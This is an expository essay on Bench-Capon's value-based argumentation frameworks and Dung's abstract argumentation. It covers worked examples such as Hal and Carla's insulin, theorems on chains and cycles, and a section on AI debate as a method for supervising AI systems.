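# Value-based argumentation and the judging of debates in which values conflict

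## Value disagreements, networks of arguments and AI debate

Value-based argumentation is a formal method for evaluating conflicting arguments when the people who judge them rank values differently. A value here is a social purpose or good, such as life or property, that accepting an argument promotes or protects, not a measure of the argument's strength or probability. The computer scientist Trevor Bench-Capon illustrates the need for this method in *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks* (2003) with a disagreement about tax. Some people want higher taxes to promote social equality, and others want lower taxes to promote enterprise. Each side accepts that the other's policy would have its intended effect, and both value equality and enterprise. They still disagree because one side cares more about equality and the other more about enterprise, and the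 government cannot both raise and lower taxes.

In real disputes about tax, people also disagree about how much enterprise a cut would encourage or how much a rise would increase equality. The example leaves out those disagreements to isolate one that further study of tax could not resolve, because neither party is mistaken about tax.

### Audiences and possible futures

Bench-Capon took the idea that people can still reason about such disagreements from the Belgian philosopher Chaïm Perelman. When Perelman began to publish in the 1930s, the logical positivists confined reason to logic and empirical fact, which excluded values. Bolduc and Frank (2023), in *The Intellectual and Cultural Origins*, describe his career as a long effort to extend reason to values, made urgent by the war, in which he led the Jewish underground in Belgium. The main result was *The New Rhetoric*, a treatise written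 with Lucie Olbrechts-Tyteca and published in French in 1958. It starts from the observation that people argue to win somebody's assent, and concludes that argumentation is "in its entirety, relative to the audience to be influenced". Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca distinguish the particular audiences a speaker faces from a "universal audience", an ideal that the speaker constructs, for instance that of all reasonable and competent people, so they do not count an argument as good merely because it sways a crowd.

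Value-based argumentation keeps the idea of a particular audience and defines it as a judge or group of judges, represented by a ranking of the values. The approach is modelled on courts, where both parties to a case may bring sound arguments, as Bench-Capon observes, and the judge then decides by preferring one argument to another. The judge should also give the parties, fellow judges and the public a reason for the preference, and one way to do this is to relate each argument to the purpose it serves.

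Persuasion outside the courts works in a similar way. Bench-Capon and Atkinson (2009), in *Abstract Argumentation and Values*, describe how the British Conservatives defended large income tax cuts for high earners in the 1980s. At party conferences, where most of the audience were high earners, they needed only to say that people deserved to keep more of what they earned. They told the wider public instead that the benefits would "trickle down" to everyone. Bench-Capon and Atkinson infer from Margaret Thatcher's two re-elections that this second argument persuaded people, but this is weak evidence because voters had many other reasons for their choice. The example does show politicians fitting their arguments to what each audience valued.

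The method allows rational people to differ about values but not about facts, based on the American philosopher John Searle's distinction between two "directions of fit" between mind and world. In Atkinson and Bench-Capon's account in *Value-based Argumentation*, there is one actual world with one history, and beliefs about the present and past have to match it. A question of fact therefore has a right answer, which complete information should settle, and a person who lets wishes influence the answer is guilty of wishful thinking. Choices have the opposite direction of fit. Many futures are possible, and people act to bring the world into line with what they want. Two perfectly rational people with perfect information can want different futures.

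Bench-Capon and Atkinson illustrate this with their own journey to a conference in Paris. Trevor wants to fly because flying is quickest, while Katie wants to take the train because it is much more pleasant. Neither can deny the other's argument. If they choose the train, the sensible conclusion is that they should take it because it is more pleasant, even though the plane is quicker. The argument for flying loses, but its claim about speed is still true. A train strike, by contrast, would rule out the train no matter how much Katie valued comfort.

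Atkinson and Bench-Capon extend the point to judges, who must follow precedent where it applies but elsewhere can shape the law towards what they think it should be. They note that the US Supreme Court split five to four in almost a fifth of its cases between 2000 and 2018. These votes show that expert judges often disagree, but they are not enough to show that values are the cause, because judges also differ over what a statute means.

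The argument from many futures to rational disagreement has a contestable step. Someone who believes that there are truths about which values matter most will reply that Trevor or Katie, or at least one party to the tax quarrel, has ranked the values wrongly. Value-based argumentation can leave that dispute open, because it needs only the weaker premise that competent people rank values differently and that nobody can currently show the others that they are mistaken.

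### Dung's argumentation frameworks

The formal part of the method rests on an earlier theory. In *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, Dung (1995) set out to explain scientifically the old saying that the one who has the last word laughs best. The theory's central idea is to ignore what arguments are made of. An argumentation framework is a pair (*AR*, *attacks*), where *AR* is a set of arguments and *attacks* is a relation on that set specifying which arguments attack which. One can draw it as a network with a dot for each argument and an arrow for each attack.

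Suppose that a debate about tax contains three arguments:

- P: The government should cut income tax, because a cut will promote enterprise.
- Q: A cut will do no such thing, because the last one brought no new enterprise.
- R: The last cut came in a deep recession, so its results show nothing about what a cut does in normal times.

Argument R attacks argument Q, and Q attacks argument P. Without R, Q would defeat P. But nothing attacks R, so R defeats Q and P is acceptable.

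Dung's definitions turn this intuition into a procedure for networks of any size. A set of arguments is conflict-free if no member attacks itself or another member. A set *S* defends an argument X if every argument that attacks X is attacked by a member of *S*; Dung then calls X acceptable with respect to *S*. In the example, {R} defends P because R attacks Q, the only attacker of P. A set is admissible if it is conflict-free and defends all of its members. The three arguments form eight sets, counting the empty one, and only three are admissible: the empty set, {R} and {P, R}. The set {P} does not defend P against Q, and {Q} does not defend Q against R. The other three sets are not conflict-free, because each contains Q together with P or R.

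A preferred extension is an admissible set that no larger admissible set contains. It represents a position that someone could defend against every attack, but could not enlarge and still defend. Here the only one is {P, R}. Dung proved that every framework has at least one preferred extension, although in some frameworks it is the empty set.

The grounded extension is more cautious. Let *F*(*S*) be the set of all arguments that *S* defends. In a finite framework, the grounded extension is the set reached by starting with the empty set and applying *F* until a step adds nothing new. The first step collects the arguments that nothing attacks, and the second adds whatever those arguments defend. In the example, *F*(∅) = {R}, *F*({R}) = {P, R} and *F*({P, R}) = {P, R}, so the grounded extension is {P, R}. Every framework has exactly one grounded extension, which is the least fixed point of *F*.

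A credulous reasoner accepts any argument that belongs to at least one preferred extension, while a sceptical reasoner accepts only arguments that belong to all of them. The two standards agree on the three-argument chain because it has only one preferred extension. Bench-Capon shows that every finite framework without cycles also has only one, where a cycle is a path of attacks that leads back to its starting point.

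### Why the plain framework leaves a dilemma open

The original tax quarrel does contain a cycle. Let H be the argument for higher taxes on grounds of equality, and L the argument for lower taxes on grounds of enterprise. The government cannot follow both, so each argument attacks the other. The set {H} is admissible because H attacks its only attacker, L, and {L} is admissible for the same reason. The set {H, L} is not conflict-free, so the framework has two preferred extensions, {H} and {L}. The grounded extension is empty because building it starts from unattacked arguments, and here there are none. A credulous reasoner may therefore accept either argument, and a sceptical reasoner accepts neither. Dung's own example has the same structure. Richard Nixon was presumably a pacifist because he was a Quaker, and presumably not a pacifist because he was a Republican.

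No definition of acceptance based only on the attacks can favour H over L, because the two can exchange names without changing the network, which leaves only their names to distinguish them. Larger dilemmas also depend on cycles of attacks. Bench-Capon proves that a finite framework in which no argument attacks itself can have two or more preferred extensions only if it contains a cycle of even length. The shortest such cycle is a pair of arguments that attack each other.

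Disputes of fact can get stuck in this way too. A retrospective on Dung's paper, *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning: 25 years later*, describes a medical disagreement with four arguments. A recommends one drug because the guidelines prescribe it, and B recommends another because a recent trial found it more effective. C is the view of some experts that the trial had too little evidence behind it, and D is the view of others that the evidence was sufficient. A and B attack each other, C and D attack each other, and C also attacks B. There are three preferred extensions, {A, C}, {A, D} and {B, D}, and the grounded extension is empty. If a later and larger study shows that the first trial was too small to trust, that finding attacks D, so C is accepted, B is rejected and A is accepted. A study of this sort could not settle the tax quarrel, because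 the parties already agree on what each policy would do. The graph of arguments and attacks does not show whether a dilemma can be resolved by evidence or only by a choice.

One response is to apply different standards to different arguments, with sceptical acceptance for arguments about facts and credulous acceptance for arguments about what to do. Bench-Capon and Atkinson grant that this correctly represents that there is a choice, but object that it gives no reason for choosing one way and no way to predict a person's next choice from earlier ones. Someone who has repeatedly put equality before enterprise will probably do so again, and a theory of argument should be able to use that. In a value-based framework, each argument is associated with a value, and an audience's ranking of the values determines which attacks succeed.

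### Debate between AI systems

In AI debate, another line of research that relies on arguments before a judge, AI systems argue opposing sides of a question and a human or a weaker AI model decides which side wins. It is meant to help people supervise systems whose work they can no longer check unaided. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it at OpenAI as a training method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI agents see a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements, and then a human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. One agent's win is the other's loss, and both learn by playing the game many times. The method depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which the paper treats as open to experiment. If the claim holds, an agent does best by being honest, and judges can reach sound verdicts on matters beyond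 their own competence.

Developers now use debate in training experiments with large language models. At Google DeepMind, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained one model both to solve mathematics problems and to act as a critic, arguing that the solutions are wrong. A weaker model judges, and its votes supply the reward for both roles. The aim is to stop the stronger model from learning to exploit the judge's errors. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had 507 people and several AI models judge debates about little-known scientific and technological developments. In both studies, every question had a correct answer, so the researchers could check whether the judge was right.

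Questions of value have no such answer key. Kenton and colleagues list "navigating subjective value judgments and tradeoffs" among the tasks for which oversight by debate is most needed. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, outlines how a developer might argue that an AI research assistant trained by debate is safe, but it covers only technical questions that involve no value judgements. This restriction is reasonable for a first safety argument, though it would be hard to maintain for a system that advises on tax, or on medical treatment that a patient may not want.

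The difficulty already appears in an example from the original proposal. Irving and colleagues imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, debating where the judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. So far the exchange concerns facts, and any judge should reach the same conclusion. But the argument that such a debate finds the best destination assumes that the judge can rank pairs of destinations. Irving and colleagues also consider the case in which Alice argues that Alaska and Bali are too dissimilar to compare. Bob must then point to an advantage of Bali that is not offset by some incomparable advantage of Alaska. In both cases, the ranking and any gaps in it are those of a single judge.

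Suppose two AI systems debate the tax rate before a panel. Both argue honestly, and each concedes the other's forecast. A judge who puts equality first favours higher taxes, and one who puts enterprise first favours lower taxes. If the panel reported a single winner, the result would mainly reflect who was on the panel. Declaring a draw would discard what the judges agreed on, including every factual point that one system established against the other. This leaves open what a verdict should contain when the people entitled to judge would rank the values differently.

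## How a ranking of values decides which attacks succeed

Two judges who rank equality and enterprise differently still start from the same arguments and the same attacks among those arguments. Bench-Capon's method uses each judge's ranking to calculate which arguments that judge should accept.

### The five parts of the framework

Bench-Capon defines a value-based framework as a list of five things, (*AR*, *attacks*, *V*, *val*, *P*):

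- *AR* is a finite set of arguments.
- *attacks* records which argument attacks which, as in Dung's theory, except that no argument may attack itself.
- *V* is a non-empty set of values.
- *val* is a function that gives each argument one value from *V*.
- *P* is the set of audiences, each of which ranks the values in *V*.

In the tax quarrel, *V* contains equality and enterprise, *val* assigns equality to the argument for higher taxes and enterprise to the argument for lower taxes, and *P* contains the two possible rankings. When there are more values, Atkinson and Bench-Capon allow *P* to contain every ranking, only the rankings of particular people, or only those that meet some constraint. People can join different audiences in different disputes, change audience during a dispute, or enter it undecided, as Bench-Capon notes in *Try To See It My Way*.

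Argument X defeats argument Y for an audience if X attacks Y and the audience does not rank the value of Y above the value of X. The arguments for higher and lower taxes attack each other, but for an audience that puts equality first, only the argument for higher taxes defeats the other.

Under this definition, an attack fails only if the audience prefers the value of the attacked argument to the value of the attacker. An attack therefore succeeds when both arguments have the same value. For example, the objection that a tax cut would deprive firms of the roads and schools they rely on appeals to enterprise, as does the argument for the cut, so no ranking of enterprise against equality can protect that argument from the objection. An attack also succeeds when the audience has no preference between the two values. A judge who has not decided between equality and enterprise is left with both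 attacks, and so with the stalemate of the plain framework. Rankings can only remove attacks, so if there is a single value, or if the audience has no preferences at all, the framework behaves exactly like Dung's.

Two simplifications keep the definition short. Bench-Capon assumes that all parties accept all the values and differ only over their order, so no one objects to an argument for action by denying that its supposed good is worth promoting. *Try To See It My Way* also treats consequences as certain and considers only whether an action promotes a value, not how much. This second assumption is strong because, for an audience that ranks enterprise above equality, no argument from equality can defeat one from enterprise, even if the gain in enterprise is tiny and the loss of equality enormous. Most people who say they care more about enterprise probably do not mean that they would accept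 so large a loss for so small a gain.

### From attacks to accepted arguments

Once the audience has a ranking, the evaluation takes four steps:

1. Delete every attack that fails for this audience.
2. Accept every argument that no remaining argument attacks.
3. Remove the accepted arguments from the network, together with all the arguments they defeat.
4. Return to step 2, and stop when no arguments remain.

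Kim, Ordyniak and Szeider (2011), in *Algorithms and Complexity Results for Persuasive Argumentation*, describe the same procedure as a way of labelling arguments. After the failed attacks have gone, an argument gets the label "in" if all its attackers are "out", and "out" if at least one of its attackers is "in". They apply it to an imaginary dispute about a city development, with two arguments about sustainability (call them s1 and s2), two about economics (e1 and e2) and two about traffic (t1 and t2). They give the arguments no further content. There are six attacks:

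- s2 attacks s1.
- s1 attacks e2 and t1.
- e1 attacks e2.
- e2 attacks s2.
- t2 attacks e1.

For an audience that ranks sustainability first, economics second and traffic last, the attack of e2 on s2 fails because economics ranks below sustainability, and the attack of t2 on e1 fails because traffic ranks below economics. No remaining attack targets s2, e1 or t2, so the audience accepts all three. s2 then defeats s1, and e1 defeats e2. With s1 defeated, t1 has no attacker left, so the audience accepts it too, and the full set of accepted arguments is {s2, e1, t1, t2}.

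An audience with the opposite ranking puts traffic first and sustainability last, so both attacks by s1 fail. The audience begins by accepting t1 and t2, and t2 defeats e1. This lets the audience accept e2, which defeats s2, so it can accept s1 as well. The accepted set is {s1, e2, t1, t2}. Both audiences accept the traffic arguments but disagree on the other two subjects.

The plain framework gives much less guidance. Its only preferred extension is {t2}, because s1, e2 and s2 attack one another in a circle and s1 also attacks t1. Each ranking makes at least one attack in the circle fail, which determines which of the remaining arguments are accepted.

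### Why each complete ranking gives one answer

Bench-Capon proved that an audience has exactly one preferred extension, and that it is not empty, if two conditions hold. The first is that the audience ranks every pair of values, with no ties. The second is that no cycle of attacks consists only of arguments that promote the same value.

The proof first shows that no cycle of defeats can survive step 1. If one did, running from X₁ to X₂ and so on to Xₙ and back to X₁, each attack in it would target an argument whose value the audience does not rank higher than the attacker's. Since the ranking is complete, the value at each step would either stay the same or fall. But the cycle ends where it began, so the value can never fall, and all *n* arguments must share one value, which the second condition rules out. Bench-Capon's own proof finds the failed attack directly, by starting from an argument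 with the lowest-ranked value in the cycle and following the attacks until one targets an argument with a different value. That value must be higher, so the attack fails.

We still have to show that a finite network without cycles of defeats has exactly one preferred extension. If we trace back from any argument to one that defeats it, then to one that defeats that, and so on, we can never return to an argument we have already visited. Because the network is finite, we must eventually reach an argument that nothing defeats, so there is always an argument to accept in step 2.

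Let *S* be any preferred extension for the audience, and let U be an argument that nothing defeats. U cannot defeat a member of *S*, because *S* would then need another member that defeats U. U could therefore be added to *S* without conflict. Since *S* is already as large as it can be, it must contain U and exclude every argument that U defeats. The same reasoning applies in each later round, because every argument that could have defeated a newly accepted one has already been defeated by a member of *S*. Each round settles at least one argument, so the procedure eventually settles them all, in the same way for every preferred extension. Dung had already proved that at least one preferred extension exists.

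For such an audience, the credulous and sceptical standards coincide. Bench-Capon, Doutre and Dunne (2007), in *Audiences in argumentation frameworks*, add that the extension is stable, meaning that accepted arguments defeat every rejected one. A judge with a complete ranking can therefore give a reason for every rejection. They also point out that the result does not hold for incomplete rankings. The simplest counterexample is the undecided tax judge, who has two preferred extensions, as does a judge who ranks equality and enterprise equally.

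### Hal and Carla

Bench-Capon's main example comes from the legal philosopher Jules Coleman. Hal, a diabetic, loses his insulin through no fault of his own. Before falling into a coma, he rushes to the house of Carla, who is also diabetic. She is out, but Hal gets in and uses some of her insulin. The debate is about whether Hal was justified and whether he owes Carla compensation.

Bench-Capon represents Coleman's view with three arguments:

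- A (life): Hal is justified, because a person may use someone else's property to save a life.
- B (property): It is wrong to infringe another person's property rights.
- C (property): If Hal compensates Carla, he has not infringed her rights.

C attacks B, and B attacks A. Nothing attacks C, and C defeats B whether an audience ranks life above property or property above life. Both audiences therefore accept A and C, and conclude that Hal may take the insulin and must pay for it, which seems to have been Coleman's position. For the audience that ranks life higher, B's attack on A fails, so it would accept A even if nobody had mentioned compensation. For the audience that ranks property higher, B's attack on A succeeds, so it accepts A only because C defeats B.

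The legal scholar George Christie did not want to insist on compensation, and Bench-Capon represents his reply with a fourth argument:

- D (life): Even if Hal were too poor to pay, he should be allowed to take the insulin, because nobody should die of poverty.

Christie then argued that if Hal would owe nothing when poor, he owes nothing when he can afford to pay. A critic might well deny this, since someone with money can still owe a debt that poverty would excuse. Bench-Capon accepts the step for the sake of the example and records that D attacks C.

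In a plain framework, this reply against compensation would make Christie lose the conclusion that Hal was justified. The attacks form a chain from D to C to B to A. D defeats C, which leaves B free to defeat A, so the only preferred extension is {B, D}.

When values are taken into account, A survives under both rankings. For an audience that ranks life first, D defeats C. B is then acceptable but cannot defeat A, so this audience accepts A, B and D. For an audience that ranks property first, D does not defeat C, so C still defeats B and the audience accepts A, C and D. A survives in both cases because D can affect it only through the two property arguments, B and C. If life ranks higher, property arguments cannot defeat A, and if property ranks higher, D cannot defeat a property argument. Christie's reply changes only the verdict on compensation, which now depends on the ranking.

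The set {A, B, D} contains both A and its attacker B. This is allowed because a set is conflict-free for an audience as long as no member defeats another, though proponents of rival theories dispute this choice. Bench-Capon and colleagues read such a pair as a concession, in this case that Hal may take the insulin even though it is wrong to infringe Carla's property rights. They add that a person should act only on the accepted arguments whose attacks all succeed. Under this rule, Hal takes the insulin for both audiences, but he owes nothing for the audience that puts life first, because B is removed, and pays for the audience that puts property first, because D is removed.

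Bench-Capon next asks how someone might resist Christie and restore the duty to pay. One attempt attacks D:

- E (property): Poverty is no defence to theft, since the law prosecutes starving people who steal food.

A in turn attacks E. The attempt achieves nothing, because E has the wrong value. Audiences that put life first ignore its attack on D, and those that put property first already accepted C without its help. Only another argument from life could move the audience that Christie has won over, for example:

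- F (life): By taking the insulin, Hal endangers Carla's life.

F attacks A, and the two arguments have the same value, so the attack succeeds under every ranking. The only reply to F so far is C, that Carla is in no danger if Hal compensates her properly. But C is a property argument, so it defeats F only for audiences that rank property above life. The table shows how the verdicts change as arguments are added, with the plain framework for comparison. Its last row includes a factual argument, G, that Carla has plenty of insulin.

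| Arguments considered | Accepted without values | Accepted if life ranks above property | Accepted if property ranks above life |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A, C | A, C | A, C |
| A to D | B, D | A, B, D | A, C, D |
| A to E | none | A, B, D | A, C, E |
| A to F | none | B, D, E, F | A, C, E |
| A to G | G | A, B, D, G | A, C, E, G |

With six arguments in the debate, the conclusion that Hal was justified in saving his life holds only for people who rank property above life. This surprising result occurs because people who rank life first must also consider Carla's life, and for them a promise of compensation does not remove the danger to her.

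More awkwardly, in the same row, the audience that puts life first accepts both F and D. It rejects the argument that Hal is justified, because he endangers Carla, yet accepts that he should be allowed to take her insulin if he is poor. The calculation is correct, but the list of attacks omits an attack by F on D, even though the danger to Carla counts just as much against D. Restricting action to arguments whose attacks all succeed does not help, since both F and D pass that test.

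An earlier paper, Bench-Capon's *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks*, models the case with a different list and gets a different result. It also has six arguments, but a single property argument, that Hal must compensate Carla, attacks both the claim that Hal is justified and the charge that he endangers Carla. The claim that Hal is justified now fails under both rankings. Audiences that put life first reject it because of the danger to Carla, and those that put property first reject it because of the unpaid compensation. Some audiences accept the claim in Bench-Capon's other model of the story, but none accept it in this one. The difference comes entirely from the choice of arguments and attacks, on which the method assumes that the parties already agree.

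### Facts rank first

Coleman's story normally includes the detail that Hal checks Carla's supply before he takes any. Bench-Capon adds this as a seventh argument:

- G (fact): Carla has abundant insulin.

G attacks F, but if "fact" were an ordinary value, an audience could rank life above it, ignore G and go on believing that Hal had put Carla in danger. Bench-Capon rules out such wishful thinking by requiring every audience to rank fact above all other values. This leaves two of the six possible rankings of the three values, and they differ only in the order of life and property. G defeats F under both, and both audiences accept A again.

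This solution needs no new kind of attack, and it expresses the distinction between beliefs and choices formally, as a restriction on *P*. Its drawback is that the label "fact" marks the kind of claim an argument makes, not whether the claim is true. A weakly supported factual argument therefore defeats every value argument it attacks unless someone produces an argument against it. If Hal only glanced at a full shelf without reading the labels, a judge might reasonably think that even a small chance of killing Carla should count, but the framework cannot represent that chance.

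When the parties dispute a fact, the framework needs an opposing argument:

- H (fact): Carla does not have ample insulin.

G and H attack each other, and since they have the same value, both attacks succeed for every audience. They form a cycle within a single value, so the theorem no longer applies. Each ranking now has two preferred extensions, one for each version of the facts.

| Ranking | If G holds | If H holds |
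|---|---|---|
| Fact, life, property | A, B, D, G | B, D, E, F, H |
| Fact, property, life | A, C, E, G | A, C, E, H |

When life ranks above property and H is accepted, Bench-Capon's paper gives the extension as {H, F, D, B}, but E also belongs in it, because only A attacks E and F defeats A. The omission does not affect the verdict on Hal. A belongs to three of the four extensions and is missing only from this one, where Carla's supply is short.

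Uncertainty about Carla's supply is enough for a determined opponent to resist the defence of Hal. Bench-Capon observes that the person being persuaded may choose whichever version of an uncertain fact suits them, while the person making the argument cannot. Someone defending Hal should therefore settle that question before arguing about values, or stipulate the answer in the description of the case, as philosophers usually do. A court can settle the question by hearing evidence, but it cannot stipulate the answer.

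The parties can also mistake a dispute about facts for one about values. Bench-Capon and colleagues reworked the case with twelve arguments and separate values for Hal's life, Carla's life, Hal's wealth and Carla's wealth. Claims about who has money carry the value "true", which ranks above the rest. On their reading, if Hal had no money, Coleman would say that Hal should leave the insulin alone, which requires ranking Carla's life above Hal's wealth. Christie would let Hal take it, which requires ranking Hal's life above Carla's wealth. Bench-Capon and colleagues conclude that the two men disagree about whose interests one may favour.

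The paper's own results suggest that Coleman's and Christie's positions differ over a fact. Coleman's includes the claim that Carla has no money to replace the insulin, and Christie's that she does. One audience can hold both value preferences, and most people presumably do, since each puts a life before money. A judge would have to weigh one life against the other only if neither Hal nor Carla could pay.

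### Are cycles within one value a mistake?

The theorem requires that no cycle of attacks stay within a single value. Bench-Capon defends this requirement on principle, and in the 2003 paper he calls such a cycle "a sure indication that the reasoning which gives rise to it is flawed". A cycle with an odd number of arguments resembles a paradox, because no argument in it can be accepted. A cycle with an even number is a dilemma, which people should resolve before they build practical arguments on it. *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* gives the best reason for treating these cycles more severely than those in a plain framework. Dung's theory leaves out information about values, so adding that information may break a cycle there. If a cycle remains once every argument has a value, there seem to be no rational grounds for choosing between its arguments.

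But information other than values may also be missing. G and H form such a cycle in the same paper, and neither side need have reasoned badly, since they do not know what is in Carla's cupboard. Bench-Capon and colleagues later wrote, more mildly, that these cycles can be seen as a flaw in how someone has formulated the framework. Even that seems too strong when a judge has to decide before the evidence is complete.

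Odd cycles are harder to defend, though they also occur in ordinary speech. In *Dilemmas and Paradoxes*, Bench-Capon imagines that John says Robin's statement is false, Mary says John's is false, and Robin says Mary's is false. If John's statement is true, then Robin's is false, so Mary's is true, so John's is false. This is a paradox, and it is sensible to accept none of the three statements. Suppose instead that each of the three, as a witness, calls another generally dishonest. The attacks form the same cycle, but there is no paradox, because John may be honest and the other two dishonest. A court would look for further evidence about the witnesses and would have no reason to accuse anyone of faulty logic. Bench-Capon accepts in that paper, which concerns Dung's frameworks, that dilemmas and paradoxes occur in natural language and that a theory of argument should have room for them.

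A different problem arises when conflicting arguments appeal to the same value. Suppose that Carla has a single dose left and that both diabetics will die without it. The argument for saving Hal and the argument for saving Carla attack each other, and both appeal to life. To remove this cycle, Bench-Capon and colleagues split the value into Hal's life and Carla's life. An audience that ranks one above the other then has a single answer. But they also describe an audience that ranks the two lives equally, which they suggest may be the neutral or "moral" one. For that audience both attacks still succeed, and there are still two preferred extensions. An impartial judge would have to decide between Hal and Carla on some other basis, such as who owns the insulin or a coin toss.

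## Arguments accepted by every audience and arguments accepted by some

Once every judge on a panel has worked out which arguments to accept, the panel can compare the results. Some arguments may appear on every judge's list and others on none, while the rest divide the panel. Bench-Capon defines three terms for describing these outcomes:

- An argument is objectively acceptable if it belongs to every preferred extension of every audience in *P*.
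- An argument is subjectively acceptable if it belongs to at least one preferred extension of at least one audience in *P*.
- An argument is indefensible if it belongs to no preferred extension of any audience in *P*.

Every audience has at least one preferred extension, so under these definitions every objectively acceptable argument is also subjectively acceptable. But Bench-Capon often uses "subjectively acceptable" only for arguments that some audiences accept and others reject. Bench-Capon and colleagues later adopted this narrower definition, although the computational problem they call "subjective acceptance" is still only to decide whether some audience accepts the argument. Sadowski and Chudziak (2026), in *From Contexts to Values*, avoid the ambiguity by calling arguments "universally accepted", "context-contingent" or "indefensible". They study attacks whose success depends on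 circumstances, such as whether an organisation is handling an emergency or making routine plans. From here on, "subjectively acceptable" has the narrower sense unless the wider one is specified.

An argument is objectively acceptable if no ranking of the values gives an audience grounds to reject it, given the attacks recorded so far. Even a bad argument meets this condition if nobody has attacked it, so the word "objectively" can mislead. For example, *Semi-Abstract Value-Based Argumentation Framework* (Jeromela, 2019), a bachelor's thesis, describes the two kinds of argument as "objectively true" and "subjectively true" conclusions.

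The definitions refer to every preferred extension because an audience can have several when the facts are in dispute, as with Carla's supply of insulin. Bench-Capon calls an argument objectively acceptable "credulously" if every audience accepts it on at least one version of the facts, as with the claim that Hal was justified, and "sceptically" if every audience accepts it on every version. No facts are in dispute in the examples below, so each ranking gives one preferred extension.

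### How values change the plain verdict

Bench-Capon's smallest example has three arguments and two values, called red and blue. Argument A is red, and B and C are blue. A attacks B, and B attacks C. One audience prefers red and the other prefers blue, but both accept A because nothing attacks it. For the red audience, A defeats B, the only attacker of C, so C is also accepted. For the blue audience, A's attack on B fails and B defeats C, so B is accepted and C is not. A is therefore objectively acceptable, and B and C are subjectively acceptable.

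In the plain framework the only preferred extension is {A, C}, so a sceptical reasoner accepts C. But an audience that prefers blue rejects C. An argument can therefore be sceptically accepted in the plain framework without being objectively acceptable.

Acceptance in the plain framework is not necessary for acceptance by every audience either. Suppose that C also attacks A, so that the three attacks form a cycle. The plain framework now has only the empty preferred extension, so even a credulous reasoner accepts nothing. Yet both audiences still accept A. If red ranks higher, C's attack on A fails. If blue ranks higher, C's attack could succeed, but A's attack on B fails, so B defeats C and thereby protects A.

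Values can also turn an argument that every sceptical reasoner accepts into one that no audience accepts. Bench-Capon and colleagues prove this with five abstract arguments, and a dispute about charging drivers to enter a city centre would have the same structure:

- T (enterprise): The city should introduce the charge, because emptier roads would speed up deliveries.
- O1 (enterprise): It should not, because the charge would cost shops their customers.
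- R1 (equality): The shops should bear that loss, because the charge would pay for buses that poorer people rely on.
- O2 (equality): The city should not introduce the charge, because it would fall hardest on poorer drivers.
- R2 (enterprise): Poorer drivers should bear that cost, because firms need reliable deliveries.

O1 and O2 attack T, R1 attacks O1, and R2 attacks O2. The plain framework accepts T because both objections have an answer. But for an audience that puts enterprise first, R1 cannot defeat O1, and O1 defeats T. For an audience that puts equality first, R2 cannot defeat O2, and O2 defeats T. The supporters of the charge have answered each objection by appealing to the value that people moved by that objection care about less. If they could answer the objection about shops with an argument from enterprise and the one about poorer drivers with an argument from equality, both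 audiences would accept T.

### Odd and even chains

Bench-Capon found an exact rule for frameworks in which each argument has at most one attacker, no cycle stays within a single value, and *P* contains every ranking. To apply it to an argument X, we trace the attacks backwards from X to its attacker, then to that argument's attacker, and so on. We divide this sequence into chains, each of which is an unbroken run of arguments with the same value. We stop when we reach an argument that nothing attacks, or when we would enter a new chain whose value has already appeared. A chain is odd or even according to the number of arguments in it, and X's own chain ends with X. The theorem then gives the status of X:

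- X is objectively acceptable if its own chain is odd and all the chains further back are even.
- X is indefensible if its own chain is even and all the chains further back are even.
- X is subjectively acceptable if any chain further back is odd.

Attacks within a chain always succeed, so an audience that accepts the first argument rejects the second, accepts the third, and so on. If it rejects the first, the pattern reverses. If a chain has an even number of arguments and the first is accepted, the last is therefore rejected and cannot defeat anything in the next chain.

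If all the chains behind X's own chain are even, every audience reaches the same verdict on X. Under any ranking of the values, the first argument of the furthest chain connected to X's chain by successful attacks is accepted, because any attack on it fails. That chain is even, so its last argument is rejected and the first argument of the next chain is accepted. This repeats until we reach X's own chain, whose first argument is also accepted. Whether X is accepted then depends only on whether its own chain is odd or even.

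Now suppose at least one chain further back is odd, and take the nearest one. An audience that ranks X's value highest can ignore everything outside X's own chain. Another audience may rank the odd chain's value highest, followed by the values of the chains between it and X's chain, in order, and then X's value. For this audience the odd chain ends with an accepted argument, which defeats the first argument of the next chain. Each even chain before X's own then begins with a rejected argument and ends with an accepted one, which defeats the first argument of the chain after it. The first argument of X's own chain is therefore defeated, which reverses the verdict on X, so the two audiences disagree.

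When we trace attacks backwards from an argument X, we can stop at a repeated value. An attack from another chain succeeds only if that chain's value ranks higher, so a chain can influence X only if the values keep rising on the way back to it, and no value can rank above itself. In the red and blue cycle, A forms an odd chain of its own, B and C form an even chain behind it, and then red returns, so A is objectively acceptable. B and C both have A's odd chain behind them, so they are subjectively acceptable.

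Bench-Capon uses the theorem to show that any cycle with an odd number of arguments and exactly two values contains an objectively acceptable argument, whereas the same cycle in the plain framework gives only a paradox. The two values alternate from chain to chain, so the number of chains is even. If every chain had an odd number of arguments, the total number of arguments would be even. At least one chain must therefore have an even number of arguments, and every audience accepts the first argument of the chain that follows it.

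In a cycle of four arguments with two values, every argument is subjectively acceptable if the values alternate or if three arguments share a value, because all the chains are then odd. If two arguments with one value are followed by two with the other, both chains are even, and both audiences accept the first argument in each chain and reject the second. The plain framework allows two preferred extensions for this cycle, but both audiences choose the same one even though they rank the values differently.

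With three values, an even chain immediately behind an argument no longer guarantees its acceptance. In *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks*, Bench-Capon considers a cycle made up of three red arguments, then two green, then two blue, in which each argument attacks the next and the last attacks the first. The first blue argument has an even green chain behind it and an odd red chain behind that. An audience that ranks red first, green second and blue last rejects this argument, and the other five possible audiences accept it. (Bench-Capon gives the rejecting order as green, red, blue, but under that ranking the red attack on the green chain fails and the first blue argument is accepted.) Everyone who ranks blue above green accepts the argument, wherever they place red. Bench-Capon sees this as a possible status between objective and subjective acceptability, because people can agree on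 the argument even if they share only part of a ranking.

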